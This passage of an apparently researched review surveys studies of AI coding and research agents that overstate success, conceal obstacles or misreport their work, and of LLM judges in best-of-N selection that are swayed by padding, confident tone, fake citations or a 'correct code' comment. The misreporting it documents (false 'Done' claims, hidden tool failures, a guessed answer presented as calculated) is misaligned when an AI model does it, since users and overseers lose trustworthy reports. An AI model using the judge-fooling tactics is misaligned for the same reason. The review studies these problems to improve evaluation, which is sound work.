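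A single model's results varied widely with the obstacle. GPT-5 always disclosed that a document did not exist, but it failed to report the broken reading tool in 62.5% of runs. Reliable reporting of one kind of obstacle is therefore weak evidence that a model will report others.

Guo and colleagues required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list, in many of their reading tasks. Removing that requirement reduced concealment from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An orchestrator that requires a fixed data format with no field for "I could not open the file" may therefore receive a false success from a subagent that would have admitted failure in prose.

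Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the same three models still concealed the problem in 25% to 50% of runs.

### Reports in real coding sessions

Agents can fail more often on benchmarks than in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 20,574 sessions that developers had made public, from 1,639 code repositories. A language model flagged episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass removed nearly half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes.

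In 22.6% of those episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. For example, an agent would report that an upload or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message would show that it had not. The figure is a share of the problems that developers complained about, not of sessions or reports, so it leaves out every false report that the developer believed or silently worked around.

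Inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but they did not necessarily become more frequent, because the number of episodes per user message fell. The trend was not statistically significant within code editors or command-line tools separately. Inaccurate self-reports were a larger share of the episodes in command-line sessions (27%) than in editors (20%), so some of the increase may reflect a shift towards command-line tools.

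Tang and colleagues also found that faulty code and inaccurate self-reporting occurred in the same session 1.2 times as often as they would if the two were unrelated. This modest association may arise partly because developers who find a bug are likely to notice that the agent had called the code finished.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) classified these misreports by type in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They started with 1,221 of the cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled and kept those in which the agent admitted or corrected the error when challenged. They could classify 339 claims. Overstated task success accounted for 69.3% of these, misreported observations such as wrong counts for 13.3%, faulty technical explanations for 12.4%, and work or evidence credited to the wrong thing for 8.3%. A few claims belong to more than one category.

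Overstated success took three main forms. The most common was claiming that the work was complete when a required part was missing. In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository. Agents also promised that code would handle conditions that it did not. Finally, they treated a partial check as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next try.

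Such cases are harder for a judge to detect than fabricated claims. The 225 tests did pass, so a judge that searches the transcript for evidence will find some. It has to detect that the evidence supports a smaller claim than the one in the report.

The 69.3% figure covers claims that a user had already caught and an agent had conceded. To see how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions that was also one of Tang and colleagues' two data sources. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. They caution that this rate describes their sample, not the whole collection.

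The standard for unfaithfulness covers claims that go beyond what the evidence supports, as well as contradictions between report and transcript. Reports contained about six checkable claims on average, so the share of individual claims that were unfaithful must be well below 37%. A longer report gives an agent more opportunities to get something wrong.

A model that has the transcript can catch many of these claims, though how many depends on the method it uses. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and the preceding transcript and asked for any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. With a procedure that directed it to the kinds of error described above, it found 87%, and a larger share of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers scored these results against their own annotations, and they acknowledge that the annotations and the detector may share some errors.

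### What developers report

Anthropic scores its models on "false completion claims", which say that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. For Opus 5, it ran about 3,200 sessions in which one model probed another in simulated situations and a third graded the behaviour. Opus 5 misled users about as often as earlier models or less often, and it improved substantially at disclosing bad or lazy work. The scores depend heavily on which situations Anthropic chose, so they help compare models but don't show how often users encounter the problem.

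Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards, but OverclaimBench tested its predecessor, Fable 5.

Fable 5's measured rate of overstatement varies widely between tests. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's guide to the model's system card, reports a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% on a test of code summaries, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled in 40% of all its reviews and in 75% of the incomplete ones. Both results can be right, because a model may have become much better at summarising a coding session honestly and still claim to have read files it never opened.

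OpenAI, like Anthropic, has acknowledged the problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding traffic.

### Why the rates differ

The published rates run from under 0.01% to over 80%, mostly because researchers divide different things by different totals.

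| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench | False claim of full coverage, or silence about a gap | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| OverclaimBench | The same | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | No mention of a broken reading tool | Tasks with that obstacle | 62.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreport of the agent's own work | Problems that developers objected to | 22.6% |
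| Anthropic, on Opus 5 | Misleading account of how the model got its answer | Monitored internal outputs | Under 0.01% |

Anthropic's tiny figure includes only cases that its automated monitoring found and that were at least as severe as an example in the system card. In that example, Opus 5 calculated an answer, saw that it was not among the options, guessed which option was in the answer key, and presented the guess as the result of a calculation. Milder exaggerations would not count, and many of the monitored outputs may not have involved any failure that the model could have concealed.

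For best-of-N selection, the most useful number would be the share of failed attempts at a given task in which the agent claims success. OverclaimBench and Guo and colleagues come close to measuring this, although a review that leaves one file unread has not necessarily failed. Laksh Advani's work on false success comes closer because it checks agents' claims against automatic tests of the outcome.

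The earlier example, in which the judge accepts every claim of success, assumed that agents report half of their failures as successes. If they reported 80% of their failures as successes, the judge would pick a correct attempt at most 35% of the time, down from 46%. A single attempt would succeed 30% of the time, so running several would hardly be worth the cost.

None of these researchers had agents compete or a judge choose a winner. Their figures are base rates for how often a judge might see overstated claims among parallel attempts. The agents' overstatement may come partly from earlier training against graders, but the researchers did not vary that training, so they could not measure how much the agents had adapted to it.

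OverclaimBench does not measure a selection effect either, but it already contains much of the data needed to test for one. Nearly every model made 20 attempts at the same task, and the team knows which reports were misleading and which defects each review found. A judge could choose among those attempts twice, once with the agents' accounts of their coverage and once without. If misleading reports were more common among the judge's picks than among the attempts it chose from, and this difference were larger when the judge could read the accounts, the overstated claims would be influencing its choice.

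## Benchmarks of how well judges pick the best attempt

Judges usually pick better attempts than random selection would, but the improvement is often less than half of what perfect selection would achieve. The benchmarks count every wrong pick regardless of its cause, so they include many errors that have nothing to do with overstated claims.

Choosing well among attempts can help a lot even with the strongest current models. Buvanesh and colleagues compare the success rate of a single attempt on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with the share of tasks that at least one of five attempts solves. The second figure is 13.0 points higher for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points higher for Claude Fable 5.1. A user gets that improvement only if something picks a successful attempt.

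### Recovery

Landesberg measures a judge by its "recovery", the share of the possible improvement that its picks deliver:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best attempts − quality of random picks)

Recovery is 100% for a perfect judge, 0% for one that does as well as random choice, and negative for one that does worse.

The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses. Two came from the same Llama-3.3-70B setup, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. Landesberg compared the response GPT-5 scored highest with reference scores that came with the dataset. The study treats those reference scores as correct, so any errors in them affect the results.

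Across all the responses, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider good enough, but its recovery was only 21%. It picked the best of the four responses 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

The correlation looks better than the picks because it mostly reflects differences between prompts, which made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get poor ones. GPT-5's scores distinguished these prompts, but that doesn't help in choosing among four responses to the same prompt. Landesberg removed the differences between prompts by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores. The correlation that remained, called the within-prompt correlation, was 0.27.

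Recovery also depends on which responses are in the pool. The dataset had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, which the main test left out. Adding it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart. A benchmark with a few obvious failures can therefore make a judge look much more useful than it would be on attempts of similar quality.

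Attempts by a single model may be especially hard to tell apart. In a pilot with four responses from one model to each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini had a recovery of 2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the figure is very uncertain.

### Ties and side-by-side comparison

GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. Two thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt received identical scores, and the top score nearly always went to more than one response, so the system had to choose among those at random. Landesberg gives the example of four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the expected quality of the pick is 0.74, the same as choosing at random without a judge.

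Landesberg next showed GPT-5 two responses side by side and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. GPT-5 was able to detect differences that the separate scores did not show. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference scores did not. Side-by-side comparison produced a winner in nearly all of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which inflates the recovery figures, but both methods judged the same pairs.

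The advantage is less certain with more than two responses. Landesberg found that recovery rose from 21% to 51% for sets of four, using whatever comparisons were available. But in two smaller tests that compared every pair, recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The 80% is so far above the 21% in the main test that the two are probably not comparable.

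Side-by-side comparison could also make exaggeration more of a problem. Landesberg cites research that found such comparisons can amplify a judge's biases. When two attempts tie, an honest report has the same chance of being picked as an inflated one. If the judge has to name a winner and slightly prefers confident claims, the inflated report could gain an advantage.

Ties also occur when judges compare agents' transcripts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave equal scores in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench V2. Their method replaces the single score with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the attempt gets 4.4.

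One of their examples involves two agents that each tried to speed up a database query without changing its results. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with that of the new one. The other agent never made this check on the real database, and its query was wrong. Gemini's written assessments mentioned the difference, but in mild terms such as "slightly cleaner". Kwok and colleagues repeated the judging 100 times with each scoring method:

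| Scoring method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the first method's ties at random would give the right answer about 56% of the time, so the finer scores helped, but they also turned some harmless ties into mistakes.

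### Finding the sound run among flawed ones

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges on the work of research agents, which look up information and write long reports with sources. They took runs by strong agents and had a language model plant one flaw, such as a missing piece of evidence, in a copy of each run, either in a step of the transcript or in a passage of the report. The model changed as little as possible so that length, formatting or style would not give the flaw away. Two human annotators checked every pair of original and flawed copy.

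A judge passed if it gave the original a higher score than the flawed copy. The best judge in each category passed 46% of the time for flaws in reasoning, 55% for flaws in tool use and 48% for flaws in reports. Because a tie counted as a failure, a pass rate below 50% doesn't mean the judge did worse than a coin toss. The judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better.

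The team then mixed each original with four to seven flawed versions, as in best-of-N selection. Accuracy fell, most sharply when the judges had to score full transcripts. Part of this drop is unavoidable because the original now has to outscore every flawed version. If a judge had a 50% chance of scoring the original above each flawed version, and the comparisons were independent, the original would beat all four only 6% of the time. The expected drop is smaller than this because the original has the same score in every comparison, so the comparisons are not independent.

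Judges missed flaws partly because they had so much material to assess. When they assessed individual steps instead of whole transcripts, GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning flaws rose from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. A judge can overlook a flaw in a long transcript even if no one has tried to hide it.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, studied attempts that failed naturally. Their 496 tasks cover search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and the agents must find the right tools in a large shared collection. Going from one attempt to four increased the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt by about half on average. Neither majority voting nor comparison by the agent's own model achieved the full gain. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew.

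The comparison method may have contributed to the problem. The model compared two attempts, kept the one it judged better, and compared that with the next until none were left. A correct attempt is eliminated if it loses a single comparison, and there are more chances for this to happen when there are more attempts.

Li and colleagues also asked models to label each of their own attempts as right or wrong. GPT-5, acting as an outside judge, generally did worse than the models did on their own work. Li and colleagues suspect that models find it easier to assess reasoning that resembles their own. But the models may have beaten GPT-5 partly by being more lenient. As the paper describes it, the measure is the share of correct attempts that a model approves, so a model that approved every attempt would get a perfect score.

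### Where judges do well

A judge with a good description of what to look for can make large pools of attempts worthwhile. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two small models answer 200 medical and 200 science questions up to 40 times each. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, and a separate, larger model graded the judge's pick. The pick beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of model, judge, subject and pool size. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 points with 40.

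The gain grew 2.2-fold, close to the prediction of the normal model from selection theory. In that model, the best of 40 draws is about 2.1 times as far above average as the best of four, and a judge of constant accuracy captures the same share of that distance in both cases. The gain showed no sign of the decline that Gao and colleagues saw when they selected from much larger pools.

But the judges saw the criteria written for each question, which the final grader also used. In practice they would often lack this advantage, since someone who asks for a bug fix seldom supplies a list of criteria. The attempts were also single answers, with no tools and no account of completed work, so the models had little opportunity to misreport what they had done.

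Kwok and colleagues obtained smaller gains on agents' work, without training a special judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of transcripts on three questions: whether the attempt met the requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs and tool results showed errors. It answered each question eight times. In the first round of the tournament, every attempt appeared once in first position and once in second, which cancels any general preference for one position. Later rounds compared the other attempts with the early leaders, which takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair.

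| Benchmark and attempts | Average attempt | Judge's pick | Perfect pick | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one by each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

Terminal-Bench V2 has only 89 tasks, so the gain there is about three more solved tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug reports and feature requests from real software projects. The best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8% of them by itself, so the judge added 1.4 percentage points over always choosing that model.

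The results are still encouraging because the judge was an older and weaker model than GPT-5.5. One of the three questions also directed the judge to the tool results, which would contain evidence if an agent claimed success after a failed command. But the published gains combine the effects of finer scores, repeated judging and the three questions, so they don't show how much any protection against false claims contributed.

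Selection can also remove a recurring error from a pool of attempts. Buvanesh and colleagues tested a method in which a model writes new solutions after reading samples of earlier ones. On one coding problem, some solutions failed because they tried to use tools that the test did not support. In a pool of 128, the share of these solutions rose from 5.8% in the first round to 40% in the last. When the judge discarded the lower-scoring half after each round, they almost disappeared, and accuracy on the problem rose from 40% to 87%. Overstated claims may be harder to filter out than attempts to use unsupported tools, which are easy to see in the text.

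### Choosing from summaries

Vaughan describes research by Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) in which a judge reads summaries of coding attempts. Their system makes 16 attempts at a task and summarises each one. It then pairs the summaries in order, the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, keeps the winner of each pair, and repeats this until one attempt is left. Eight votes decide each pairing, so a full tournament takes 120 votes.

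Kim and colleagues found that summaries worked better than full transcripts for both models they compared them on, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on both coding benchmarks. They attribute this to full transcripts being long and noisy, which fits the finding in *Time to REFLECT* that judges miss flaws in long runs.

The same model makes the attempt, writes the summary and votes. It writes the summary from the whole transcript, including the agent's recorded thoughts, and is supposed to cover the main ideas, decisions, progress and failures. No separate step checks the summary against the transcript, so the summary could repeat an agent's mistaken belief that its fix worked. The model could also correct that mistake, since it rereads the full transcript. The better picks suggest that the summaries preserved more useful evidence than they lost, but they don't show how often the summaries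 repeated false claims.

The system's largest reported gains come from combining selection with a second round of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified and from about 47% to 59.1% on Terminal-Bench. In these runs, the tournament first chose four summaries, 16 new agents read them before making fresh attempts, and a second tournament chose the winner. A false claim in one of the four summaries could therefore mislead the new agents as well as the judge.

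Comparing the whole list at once worked best in *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, but Kim and colleagues got their best results from comparing two summaries at a time, and Buvanesh and colleagues settled on groups of four. The best group size probably depends on how long the material is and how capable the judge is.

### What repeated judging cannot fix

Buvanesh and colleagues' split of ranking errors into variance and bias explains why extra votes eventually stop helping. For a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, let p be the chance that the judge fails to rank the correct one higher. The expected error, p, is the sum of two parts:

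p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

Suppose a judge is wrong about one pair of attempts 30% of the time and about another pair 70% of the time. Taking the majority of nine independent judgments reduces the first error rate to 10% but raises the second to 90%. The judge is much more consistent, but its average error rate is still 50%. Extra judging helps overall only if the number of pairs the judge usually gets right exceeds the number it usually gets wrong.

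Repeating judgments brings similarly limited gains on agents' work. Buvanesh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro make eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and then compare summaries of them. As it repeated the comparison more times, its accuracy levelled off about 9 percentage points below the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt. Kwok and colleagues found that using 16 judgments instead of one raised accuracy on pairs of transcripts only from 74.7% to 77.5%. In Landesberg's data, averaging five scores cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

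Using a different judge may help even when adding votes from the same judge does not. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues found that having other models judge a small model's solutions, instead of the small model itself, could reduce the bias. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse than models judging themselves, but the results may differ because of how judges were scored. Buvanesh and colleagues counted wrong solutions ranked above right ones, so a judge could not improve its score by approving everything.

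If judges all preferred confident reports, or all misunderstood the task in the same way, adding more judges would not fix the problem. Ranking errors alone are not enough to tell which of the two problems the judges have.

### Two judges with the same recovery

In a hypothetical test, each task has one correct attempt and one failed attempt. Half of the failed attempts claim success and half admit failure. One judge picks the correct attempt 60% of the time regardless of what the failed agent claims. Another picks it 80% of the time when the failed agent admits failure but only 40% of the time when the agent claims success.

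| | Correct attempt | False success | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Judge unaffected by claims | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Judge swayed by claims | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Both judges have a recovery of 20%, so a benchmark that records only whether the pick was correct would score them equally. Yet the first picks fewer false successes than random selection would, and the second picks more. Low recovery alone therefore doesn't show that a judge rewards exaggeration, because ties, random variation and overlooked flaws can all cause it even when every report is honest. To test whether claims sway a judge, researchers have to change the report's claims while keeping the work the same.

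## Experiments on length, confidence and style

When two attempts are about equally good, presentation can decide which one a judge picks. Researchers test this by changing one feature of a text, such as its length or tone, while keeping the substance the same. Many judges mark down hedged wording, and fake citations fool some of them. Extra length helps with some judges and hurts with others. Most of these experiments use answers, papers or programs, not agents' reports.

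### Length and formatting

In 2023, Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality, according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026).

Longer answers are often better, so a judge that prefers them may be rewarding the extra information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tests this by comparing a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better with its accuracy when the shorter answer is better. A large gap suggests that length itself affects the verdict.

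*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) instead controlled what the extra length contained. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. In another 25, the shorter answer was the complete answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was better. All five judges picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, but they differed on the padded answers.

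Soumik also paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds features such as headings and bullet points. If a coin toss settles ties, the results translate into these chances of winning:

| Judge | Padded version beats shorter one | Markdown beats plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 55% |
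| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 84% |

The readability that markdown can add doesn't seem to explain the judges' preference for it. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

Formatting matters much less when one answer is wrong. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave wrong solutions to math problems professional formatting and left the right ones as plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right solution 98% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95% and Gemma 4 91%. On math problems that test for a preference for length, they picked the right solution 94%, 95% and 76% of the time, respectively. Gemma 4 is newer than any of Soumik's judges, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee that a judge is free of this bias.

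*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no correlation between length and verdicts, about 0.01 or less for each of 21 judges, including models from early 2026. Those judges included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which favored padding in Soumik's test. The two results probably differ because Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of chatbot answers, which vary in much besides length. Their result suggests that length seldom dominates such comparisons, but it doesn't show that newer judges ignore padding when little else separates two attempts.

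Padding can also make a correct solution less likely to be picked. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on math solutions that a language model had rewritten to be two to three times longer without changing the answer. Four of the five picked the correct solution more often when it was concise. One picked it 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) has the closest design to best-of-N selection among agents. It describes nine ways to damage an agent's transcript, such as repeating steps to make it longer and worse or inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but reports no results for any of them. On ordinary text, a small Qwen judge preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi comparisons (25%), though these samples are small.

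Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had three recent AI judges and 151 people rate how 25 models answered everyday prompts. Across the models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges were rating wordiness rather than quality, so this doesn't show that they reward length. Part of the gap also comes from noise in people's ratings, which had a reliability of only 0.31. That would limit their correlation with word count to about 0.56 even if people's underlying judgments matched it perfectly.

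### Confident and hedged wording

The largest of these experiments on tone used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each paper, telling it to keep the evidence and the scope of the claims the same. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedges, such as "appears", per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions. The hedged versions also had fewer "boosters", words such as "clearly" that stress certainty. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

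| Judge | Confident version higher | Tie | Hedged version higher | Confident version wins if a coin toss settles ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 54% | 6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 37% | 27% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 39% | 9% | 72% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 55% | 10% | 63% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 26% | 19% | 68% |

The average difference was between 0.1 and 0.8 points, so a clearly better paper would usually still win. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 3% only in their hedged version.

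Three of the judges also rated versions in which only the hedges or only the boosters had changed. Adding hedges to the confident papers lowered all three judges' scores. Removing boosters made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and adding them to hedged papers did not reliably help. These judges penalized caution more than they rewarded emphasis. In best-of-N selection, an agent that mentions its doubts could lose even to an equally good rival that doesn't exaggerate.

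The rewriting may have changed the substance too. The hedged versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals and scored lower than the confident ones on an automatic check of factual consistency. A careful reader might also reasonably trust a paper less when its authors sound unsure. The same is true of agents' reports, where "probably fixed" can accurately describe a patch that the agent tested once.

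In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored answers to job interview questions, giving confident answers an average of 3.28 and hedged answers an average of 2.61.

Tone had much less effect when the judge could tell which answer was true. Yin and colleagues took factual questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark and made the wrong answers sound certain and the right ones tentative. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right answer 99% of the time, and the other two judges at least 92%. A judge can't check a research paper's results from memory, and it often can't check a patch that way either.

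The effect of assertiveness also depends on the judging procedure. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidates more assertive and measured how far the judges' verdicts shifted. The shift was 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt, depending on the judge, and 8 to 14 points with a procedure called SCoT, apparently because SCoT's rubric gave credit for qualities such as fluency and authority. With another procedure, PBP, the shift was 2 points or less. A rubric that gives points for definiteness, like the one Xu and colleagues used on GAIA, may have the same weakness as SCoT's.

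### Citations, labels and self-descriptions

Fake citations misled the judges far more than a confident tone did. When Yin and colleagues added invented studies and institutions to the wrong answers, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 79% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71% and Gemma 4 51%, which is about chance. The experiment has no figures for unaltered answers, but the judges' high scores in the test of confident wording, which drew on the same benchmark, show that they could recognize most of the right answers. The citations therefore probably changed the winner in at least a fifth of the contests for each judge. An agent could mislead a judge in a similar way by citing documentation that doesn't exist.

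Some cues come from the system that runs the judge, not from the agent. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favored responses labeled as an expert's over those labeled as an ordinary person's, and favored those labeled as a language model's least. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, added such cues to the instructions for judges of code without changing the code. Accuracy rose when the cue favored the correct program and fell when it favored the other. An irrelevant distraction also cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77% to 63% when it compared software tests. An agent usually can't write the judge's instructions, but an orchestrator that tells the judge which model made each attempt might accidentally introduce this kind of bias.

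Contreras found a possible link between judges' ratings and how models describe themselves. Each of the 25 models filled in a questionnaire about its own behavior. On responsiveness (adapting to and engaging with the user), the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's. Controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the association with the judges' ratings. But this is one trait out of five, the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for multiple tests), and Contreras calls it suggestive. The judges rated the models' answers to prompts, not their questionnaires, so the result doesn't show that a flattering self-description changes a judge's rating.

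### Comments and extra code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect programs, added comments or unused code that didn't change their behavior, and asked judges whether each program was correct. The simplest change was to put the words "correct code" at the top. This raised the share of incorrect Python programs judged correct from 37% to 49% for GPT-4o, from 19% to 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 17% to 42% for Llama 3.1 70B.

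The comment also made the judges accept more correct programs. It would mislead a judge most if only the incorrect program had it. Even then, GPT-4o accepted correct Python programs without the comment far more often (85%) than incorrect ones with it (49%). For Llama 3.1 70B on JavaScript, the rates were 49% and 48%, so the comment nearly eliminated the advantage of being correct.

As with the hedged papers, modest claims hurt a program's chances more than boastful ones helped. Comments claiming that an expert had written the program had little effect, but when a comment suggested that the author was a beginner, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 48% of correct JavaScript programs, down from 67%.

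Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight made Python programs five to six times longer and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate from 37% to 53%.

These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and more recent ones may be harder to mislead. Faros AI's *The effort halo*, an undated page from a company that sells evaluations of coding tools, reports that comments praising a failed patch changed its score by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding logging and error handling to failed Python patches lowered their scores by 0.05. Faros AI's judge scores patches against a checklist of requirements, which may make it less open to persuasion than a judge that only labels patches correct or incorrect.

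The company did find that overall coding style seemed to matter. Failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 when the model ran in one coding tool and 0.47 in another. Some of that gap may reflect quality rather than style, because one tool's failed patches may have come closer to working. Faros AI adds that the style effect was at chance level in its own best-of-N selection, but gives no figures.

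### What other agents say

A judge that compares several attempts also sees what the other agents concluded. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested whether this kind of information changes how a judge rates an answer. Six judges rated the same answers with and without statements from six simulated people, who all supported the right answer, all supported a wrong one, or were evenly split.

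On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B rated an answer higher when the six people were right and lower when they were wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two smaller models did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no change. Contrast may explain the opposite pattern, since a decent answer could look better beside wrong ones, but the experiment didn't test this. GPT-5.4-mini was the newest judge, so the effect isn't confined to older models.

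It's unclear how often this would change which attempt wins, because Guerra and colleagues had judges rate answers one at a time and did not measure changes in ranking.

The statements also influenced the agents. When all six people had endorsed a wrong answer on TruthfulQA, the agents' average support for it rose from 14% to 33%, as estimated by a classifier. Summaries of earlier attempts could mislead the agents in Kim and colleagues' system in the same way.

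### Reference answers and running the code

Judges distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better when they have a reference answer. Guerra and colleagues had four judges use a five-point scale to rate answers already known to be right or wrong. On average, the judges rated right answers 1.6 points higher than wrong ones when they couldn't see the correct answer, and 3.3 points higher when they could. Presentation should therefore matter less when judges have a reference answer, but the researchers didn't test whether having one reduced the effect of the six people's statements. Moon and colleagues likewise didn't test whether comments still sway a judge that has reference code.

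When Gemini 2.0 Flash was prompted to write test cases before scoring Python programs, the "correct code" comment raised its false acceptance rate by 7 points instead of 12. But its accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 72% to 67%.

Recent judges can accept a lot of faulty work even when they can run the code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that had passed a benchmark's original tests. Of these patches, 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could run the code and write their own tests, and they saw no messages from the agents that had made the patches. They still accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model and how much effort it used. Some of these acceptances may be defensible, because the task description may not have required the behavior that the stricter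 tests checked in 32 of the 55 patches. The study didn't vary the style of the patches, so it can't show whether running code keeps a judge from being swayed by good presentation.

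## Tests of whether a claim of success sways the judge

The two main studies of whether a claim of success sways a judge seem to disagree. In one, judges could barely tell false successes from real ones, and they rated admitted failures much lower than false successes. The other, a large randomized test, found that showing judges the agent's closing message had no detectable average effect on how much failed work they accepted.

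### How often customer-service agents falsely claim success

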